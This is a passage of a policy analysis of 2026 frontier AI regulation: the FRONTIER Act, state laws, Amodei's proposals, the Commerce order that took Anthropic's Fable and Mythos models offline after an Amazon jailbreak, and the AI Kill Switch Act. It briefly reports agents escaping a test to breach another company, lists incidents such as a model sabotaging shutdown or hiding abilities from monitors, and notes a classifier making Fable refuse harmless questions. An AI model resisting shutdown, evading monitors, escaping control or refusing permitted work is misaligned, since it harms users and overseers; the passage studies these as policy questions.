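The main federal bill would restore several duties that the states dropped. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). OpenAI's breach became public the same week. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes one supporter who presented the breach as the kind of incident companies should not be able to keep private, and another who called the bill "not perfect" but something that could pass.

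The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes duties that grow with a company's size. Every company that trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a transparency report for each new model. Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and have revenue above $50 million, would also need a safety framework and an annual outside audit. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to continually assess whether their safeguards are good enough. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could temporarily restrict the model's development, internal use or release.

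The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also closes the reporting gap in SB 53. It defines critical safety incidents to include losing control of a model, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and unauthorised access to its weights.

Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act contains a safety standard, but a flexible one. A company must reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. If officials compare expected values, a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion, because its expected damage would be $10 billion. The standard would therefore allow more risk from models that are more profitable and useful.

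Another weakness of the bill is that it would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall outside the law until Congress amends it. DeepSeek's R1 showed that costs can fall quickly. The European AI Office, by contrast, can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.

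The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers of advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and bar them from releasing a model unless they did. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day. The bill would punish a company for refusing the test, but it would not automatically block a model that did badly. The Energy Department would use the results to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. This is also a form of watchful waiting, but with the government monitoring the models instead of relying on companies to do it.

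### The dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, which are catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says this restriction is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and help enforce the federal law.

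This is the narrowest of several recent attempts to override the states. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year block on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws they considered too burdensome. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) named California's and New York's laws as likely targets. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to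 the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Supporters of a single federal law say companies should not have to follow different rules in every state. This argument is weaker for frontier safety than for most AI regulation, because the states have largely copied one another. A company that follows the strictest rule in each area, such as New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and Illinois's audit requirement, would comply with most of what all three states require.

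Amodei wants federal law to be a floor on safety that states can build on. Mowshowitz agrees in thezvi, and would let Congress override the states only on the specific points that a federal law already covers. Their case rests partly on the fact that states passed all the frontier safety laws the United States has. Under the FRONTIER Act, states could not respond if the Commerce Department wrote weak rules or Congress failed to update the thresholds. But no state law contains a safety standard or a power to stop a model. Someone who thinks these matter most could reasonably accept the FRONTIER Act's override of state law to get them, if they survive the rest of the legislative process. The record in California and New York gives little reason to assume that they will.

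### A return to voluntary promises

While Congress debated, the White House twice chose voluntary measures over binding ones. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026, a senior official said the administration was studying an order that would require companies to prove future models safe before releasing them. The June order only invited companies to let the government test their models early, CSIS reports.

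On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

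The accord reverses the order that the prototype theory predicts. Illinois had already made outside audits a legal duty, and the FRONTIER Act would extend that duty to the whole country. Under the accord, the same idea is a voluntary commitment again. The accord may still help before Congress acts, because companies that have already hired auditors will find an audit law easier to accept. But it also gives legislators who oppose such a law the argument that the companies are dealing with the problem themselves.

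### Amodei's five principles

Two months later, Amodei asked Congress to make several of Anthropic's own practices compulsory. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles that he published on 30 November:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
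2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test every frontier model, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law controls how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

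The last principle would make the if-then commitment law. Companies could not train or deploy more capable models until they met matching safety standards, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. Anthropic had removed a similar promise from its own policy nine months earlier because its rivals had not made one. Asking for a law that binds everyone is consistent with that decision. Stanton quotes Amodei giving a similar reason for not relying on self-regulation: one company that does not comply can endanger everybody, even if all the others are careful.

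He would also leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new rules. Otherwise, a company could treat the legal minimum as protection from lawsuits and have less reason to do more.

The speed limit, the newest idea, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

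A simple calculation shows why the comparison fits. Suppose that building the next model takes 12 months with the help of existing models, and that using a new model makes the work *s* times faster. If the company has to wait *w* months before using the new model, the job takes *w* + (12 − *w*)/*s* months. The figures below are illustrative, with 60 days rounded to two months and 90 days to three.

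| How much faster the new model makes the work | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.0 months | 6.2 months | 7.0 months | 7.5 months |
| 10 times | 1.2 months | 1.6 months | 3.0 months | 3.9 months |
| 100 times | 0.1 months | 0.6 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 months |

A 90-day wait is a modest delay when AI speeds up research only moderately. If AI speeds up research a hundredfold, the wait takes up almost all of the time between models, and people get three months to study a model instead of a few days. The rule is therefore a small burden now and would matter most if recursive self-improvement began in earnest.

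The wait would work only if the law defined a new model well. Stanton reports that Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might divide one large advance into several small ones and argue that none was significant. Officials would also need access inside the company to know which model its researchers were using, which is one reason the speed limit depends on embedded evaluators.

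### Whether the rules protect the largest firms

Many critics see such proposals as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the outside auditors Amodei wants would come from a small AI safety movement with close ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that frontier companies can afford the lawyers that new rules require, so the rules let them keep everyone else out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also complains that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut AI down, despite saying much about controlling AI itself.

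Size thresholds limit the burden that regulation puts on smaller competitors. A start-up that builds products on other companies' models doesn't train a frontier model, so SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would give it no duties as a frontier developer. A challenger large enough to need an annual audit under the FRONTIER Act would have spent at least $1 billion on AI. Even a $10 million audit would cost at most 1% of that, which is unlikely to decide whether the company can compete. A waiting period might even help challengers by slowing the company that has just moved ahead and giving the others time to catch up.

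The worry about auditors is harder to dismiss, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them have worked for the companies or received money from the same donors. The FRONTIER Act would bar an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and would require a congressional watchdog to report each year on how independent the verification organisations are. But the developer could still choose and pay its auditor. Illinois gives auditors their own legal duties and penalties, which may make them more careful, though CSIS warns that this could deter independent researchers and leave fewer auditors to choose from.

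The record so far suggests a different kind of capture from the one Le Pogam describes. In California and New York, companies used their influence mainly to remove duties and did not target small competitors. The largest firms can satisfy the resulting laws mostly by continuing what they already do. Le Pogam also worries about officials. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and the FRONTIER Act would let a company challenge an order at a hearing and in court.

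### Whether the rules are too weak

Other critics think these proposals demand far too little. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by repeating his call for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban and a slowdown rest on different beliefs about whether anyone can make such systems safe, because a 90-day wait would only postpone the disaster if nobody can.

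Mowshowitz has a more practical objection. The major companies already test their models and publish risk reports, and he doesn't see how a law could require reports that a determined company would find hard to manipulate. He values the existing reports because companies often disclose embarrassing things in them. But companies disclose these things voluntarily, and one that wants to reveal nothing can satisfy a reporting law with a document that contains very little information.

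SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which helps prosecutors act against a company that lies. The ban is much less useful against a company that tests badly and truthfully reports finding nothing. To address poor testing, a law needs auditors who can repeat the tests and a standard that a model can fail.

Supporters of disclosure reply that a mild law can lead to a stricter one. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change which models and companies the law covers, and the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual figures on incidents from the same date. Legislators would learn from those figures how often companies report a serious problem. If the Hugging Face breach is not included, legislators will also know that they defined an incident too narrowly.

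## Government power to stop a model

None of the state laws lets an official switch off a dangerous model. In June 2026, however, the US government used an export control law to take two of Anthropic's models offline within hours. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government had caused a company to suspend general access to a model.

To stop a model, officials need the legal power to act and an order that the company can carry out. The company needs a way to challenge a mistake, and someone has to decide when the model can return. In June, officials issued an order and obtained compliance quickly, but their legal basis was doubtful and they had almost no process for review.

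### What prompted the order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and fixing flaws in their own defences. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

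Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny this when a congresswoman asked him. He testified that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a different part of the department, was responsible for the evaluation, and that no other department had needed to approve the order.

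The government had already helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said officials had approved the release, though that person had an interest in saying so. If the account is right, officials changed their minds within three days because of something that neither Anthropic nor the government's own testers had found. The warning came from another company, which also sells access to Anthropic's models. A government that relies on developers to report dangers may therefore learn more from the developers' business partners.

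### What the government ordered

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

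Americans in the United States could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and only about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It therefore cut off everyone worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, while its other models kept running.

Reddie suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but the practical difficulty was real. Many people use a model through another company's software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the order could cover those users too. Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of both its customers and their employees.

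### What Anthropic disputed

Anthropic obeyed but called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and it unlocked one narrow behaviour. Thousands of hours of testing had not turned up a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

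Anthropic later tried the same tasks on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight could write the exploit code that had alarmed officials. If this result holds, the order did little to keep that ability from foreign intelligence services, which could use another model. Anthropic also argued that no company can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so a general policy of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

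Anthropic had an interest in reaching these conclusions, but it had some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government published no evidence to the contrary. Outsiders could not judge whether it had classified reasons for concern, or whether a jailbreak that reveals only simple flaws today might lead to a more serious one.

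The lack of reasons also made it hard to rule out a political motive, since President Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models over its contract dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was.

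### An uncertain legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence because a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Just Security notes that the department regularly sends these "is informed" letters about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never before used one to control access to an AI model.

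The main legal problem is that a model's users send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back without receiving the model's weights. The export control bureau had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked this power. Lutnick's order also covered the whole world, while the rule about military intelligence names particular countries.

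The government could respond that a model's answers are "technology," which export rules define to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Lawfare suggests that answers could qualify if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog objects that Lutnick restricted the models and did not specify any answers or the controlled items they would help make.

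No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore try the same approach again, but a company that resisted might persuade a judge to block it.

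On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what would have to happen before the models could return. A company or a court would need the same answers to judge whether an order was justified.

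### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, including foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who was using the models, since it could check the organisations on the list but not Fable's users.

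On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. He cited his department's evaluation of the risk that the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had represented Legion, criticises him for setting no criteria for restoring them and promising no hearing or appeal.

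Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable also refused to answer basic biology questions for some users.

The new classifier probably did not make the world much safer, because weaker models could do what it blocked. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order. The government probably gained more from Anthropic's promises about future models. The company offered earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to help officials test them, computing power for joint research, and quick warnings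 about serious jailbreaks.

### What the June case proves

A government can take a released model offline within hours, even one offered to hundreds of millions of people, and it needs no new law or court order to do so. This counters the view that a frontier company is too powerful, or its product too widespread, to stop. It also gives some support to watchful waiting, because the government acted on a warning before anyone had reported serious harm.

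But the conditions were unusually favourable for a shutdown. The models ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, the company was American, and it chose to obey at once. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable in the three days it had been public, and any who had could switch to an older model. A government would find it much harder to shut down a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

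The order also did not cover some of the most dangerous uses of a model. It restricted only foreigners' access, so Anthropic could have continued to train the model, and its American staff could have used it to build the next one. Export controls are poorly suited to a model that might escape its developer's control or speed up AI research, since those dangers don't depend on anyone's nationality. They are also poorly suited to preventing misuse, since the order would have legally allowed an American criminal to use Fable but not a British hospital's security team.

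The case changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. The case also had some deterrent effect on customers. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, a manager at the security firm Black Duck said that security leaders around the world had become wary of relying on models that could suddenly disappear.

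### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

Kessler meant cooperation through the process in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days before the Fable order. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Developers could ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides. They could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

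Trump also ruled out using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models. Commerce's action ten days later did not contradict this in a strict legal sense, because the disclaimer applies only to that section of the order, and the order left departments' existing legal powers alone. For a company, though, the voluntary review differs little from a compulsory licence, because declining it risks a compulsory order with little notice.

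The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. Developers may refuse to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new funding. It also bases the definition on cyber abilities alone, so a model whose only danger was that it could help make a biological weapon might not qualify.

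By the company's account, government testers examined Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but a jailbreak still surfaced within days. Review before release gives officials a chance to find problems, but they also need a way to respond to those that appear later. Companies can also end voluntary access. ITPro reports that Anthropic withheld a later model, Mythos 5.1, from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had taken part in the company's earlier pre-release testing.

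### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has a more regular procedure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, including through direct technical access. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a systemic risk. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

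A provider that breaks the rules or refuses such a demand faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has procedural rights and can take its case to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider first and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. In the Fable case, by contrast, Anthropic negotiated without a published procedure, and Lutnick could decide for himself whether it had kept its commitments.

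These powers address several objections to the June order, because a company can find out in advance which rules apply and what officials may do. They also depend on evidence about the model rather than its users' nationality. But restricting a model's sale in Europe would not stop a company from training or using it in California. The Commission could put pressure on the company by closing a large market to it, but could not switch the model off worldwide as Anthropic did in June.

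### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a US government power designed specifically to stop AI models. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off users and shut the system down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The bill was still in committee in late November, but Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

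The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement would exempt a company's newest model. Fable 5 did not exist in 2025 and so earned nothing that year, which means the government might have had to wait until 2027 to use the new power on it. Congress may have meant revenue from all of a company's large models, but that isn't in the text. The department would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, so it might be able to correct this.

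A company would have 15 days from learning of a "covered incident" to report it. The bill lists four kinds, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
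- The system escapes control, which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

This is broader than California's SB 53, because only the second kind requires anyone to suffer harm. The fourth kind could be too broad, because an AI agent that misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong files is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. If companies reported every such mistake, officials could miss the serious ones.

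Once the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. Before issuing the order, it would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify this, for example by inspecting the site, and would have to explain the order to Congress.

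The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company would have 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. Over 18 days, the length of the Fable suspension, that would come to $360 million, far above the cap in SB 53. Breaking the bill's other rules could cost $2 million a day.

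### Whether the bill fits the cases behind it

Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Fable order and the Hugging Face breach. It says that Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly" and that the bill addresses the problems in both cases, but the bill's text may not cover either one.

The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system or provoke it to misbehave, or during "other structured testing". According to Broadband Breakfast, the test also used a model that OpenAI had not yet released, but the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty to report the breach and that the department had no power to order a shutdown.

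The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that OpenAI's agents had left theirs when they broke into another company's systems. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might still treat the whole episode as a test. Lieu's office also blames GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to offer to selected customers in June. That could help the government show that one of the models was on offer, but the government would then have to meet the revenue test, and GPT-5.6 Sol had earned nothing the year before.

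The draft's definitions may fit the breach poorly because the sponsors seem to have written them before they knew about it. The text on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The breach still gave the sponsors a powerful example, and Congress could fix the definitions by counting any test whose effects reach outside the test environment and by covering internal use before release.

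The bill fits the Fable case no better. Amazon's researchers had tricked the model into helping them pursue an unintended goal. Fable had not pursued such a goal of its own, resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or caused large-scale damage. The department could issue an order only if an incident "has occurred". A credible risk of one would not be enough, although the department must consider such risks when it writes rules about what companies must be able to do. If the government found a dangerous weakness, it would therefore have to wait for an incident or fall back on export controls.

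There is some reason for this restriction, since it stops an official from shutting down a company's product on a vague suspicion. But it gives up much of the benefit of watching for danger. The FRONTIER Act would keep that benefit by letting officials act before an incident. The Kill Switch Act is more useful once a released system has started to misbehave, because officials then need to know that its developer can stop it.

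### What no order can reach

Every power described so far works through an order to a company that controls its model. A company loses that control once it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download them and run the model on their own computers. Reddie notes that nobody can practically contain a model once it has spread this way. A government can ban further downloads from American websites and punish people it catches using the model, but it can't delete every copy.

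Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that published a model's weights, sold access to the model and met the other conditions would have to keep the ability to shut it down, but it could do so only on its own servers. If the company published the weights without offering access itself, the bill might not cover it. Officials would have to consider how companies share weights when they revise the definitions, but they could not restore control that a company had given up.

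Governments also have little power over foreign developers. Lutnick could threaten Anthropic with criminal penalties because its offices and staff are in the United States, but he could not have made a company in Beijing switch off its servers. A government can keep a foreign model out of its own market, as the Commission can in Europe, but the developer could keep serving customers elsewhere. The order against Fable removed an American product just as Chinese companies were releasing competitors. Keven Knight, the head of the security firm Talion, told ITPro that China's 360 Security Technology had launched a platform similar to Mythos the week before the restrictions ended.

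Theft creates both problems even when a model has not been published, because the thief controls a copy and may be abroad. The thief can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. Switching off the original would hurt legitimate users and leave the stolen copy running. A government that wants to be able to shut a model down therefore needs security rules in place long before it orders a shutdown.

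Shutting down a model can't undo what it has already done. On 12 June, Anthropic could stop Fable from answering new questions, but people who had used it in the previous three days still had any code and instructions it had given them.

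## Whether intervention can come in time

A government that can stop a model still has to do so before the harm. In the decision model for waiting, *q* stood for the chance that it would. That chance depends on two lengths of time. The response time starts when a model acquires a dangerous ability and ends when someone stops the model:

response time = detection + disclosure + decision + legal authority + compliance

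The window starts at the same moment and ends when the ability causes irreversible harm. Intervention comes in time if the response time is shorter than the window. Some parts of the response time can be cut to zero. For example, a legislature can create the legal authority years in advance so that officials don't have to wait for it in an emergency.

### Emergency orders and new laws

The fastest way to intervene is an order under existing powers, like the one that took Fable 5 offline three days after its release. The model had already existed inside Anthropic for at least several weeks, so the actual delay was longer. Officials also can't issue an order before they receive the report that prompts it. The Australian government learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal after 84 days. If news of a dangerous ability took that long to reach officials, and they then needed three days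 to act, the response would take 87 days, almost all of them before officials knew about the danger.

If officials lack the power they need, they have to wait for a new law. The three state laws on frontier AI give an idea of how long that takes:

| Law | Introduced | Signed | First duties apply | All main duties apply | Introduction to full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
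| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025; final text 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | 3 February 2026, as SB 3312 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 23 months |

The California dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. For New York, the introduction date comes from *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and the final signing and start dates come from Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating the development of frontier AI models*. The Illinois law is harder to date because SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, and the Senate replaced its entire text in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety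 Measures Act*. The table instead counts from a separate bill with the AI law's name, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), which a senator filed in February 2026.

The average is about 19 months, so a year and a half is a reasonable estimate for a new frontier AI law, though it may be too low because it leaves out every bill that failed. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* traces SB 53 back to SB 1047, which its sponsor introduced in February 2024. As first written, SB 1047 would have required developers to determine that a model lacked hazardous capabilities before releasing it. California took 23 months from the introduction of that bill to get a law that requires much less. A law that let officials stop a model would probably meet more resistance. Amodei expects Congress to need several years.

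But much of the delay is deliberate. The Illinois legislature passed its law less than four months after the first bill appeared, and both chambers approved the final version within nine days of each other. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the framework and audit duties begin only in 2028, so more than three-quarters of the 23 months comes after the governor's signature. Legislators who believed they were facing an emergency could make a law take effect at once. They would have less time to get it right, though, and Illinois also had California's text to copy.

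### How far models advance in the meantime

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> over *t* months.

Estimates of *d* vary. METR's original figure was about seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more and longer tasks, left that long-run figure unchanged but found a doubling time of only 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent rate at roughly four months. The table shows how many times longer a model's tasks would become during different response times:

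| Response time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.02 times |
| 87 days | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 18 months | 6 times | 23 times | about 70 times |
| 23 months | 10 times | 54 times | about 230 times |

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks in early 2026. Eighteen months later, models would manage tasks of about nine working days at the slowest growth rate, seven working weeks at the middle rate and five months at the fastest. An emergency order would apply to roughly the model that alarmed officials, but by the time a new law took effect, companies would be building something much more capable, even at the slowest rate.

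Task length doesn't measure danger, though, so a model that can do tasks 23 times longer isn't 23 times more dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are tidier than most real work. AI agents do worse on messier tasks. The results are therefore some evidence of whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack, but very little evidence of whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

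The growth rates are also uncertain. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its revised set, and it estimated the rest. It later corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons. The correction lowered some of them by 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The 89-day figure predates that correction, and METR gave no margin of error for it. For the period since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, with a range from 107 to 161. Over 18 months, that range alone allows for 11-fold to 35-fold growth.

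### Dangers that begin inside a company

A model can be dangerous before anyone releases it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that a laboratory may discover a danger only after building the model, and that someone could steal the model or release it by accident in the meantime. The think tank wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development begins. Checks before release would come too late to prevent theft or accidental release during training and internal deployment, when the government may not know that the model exists.

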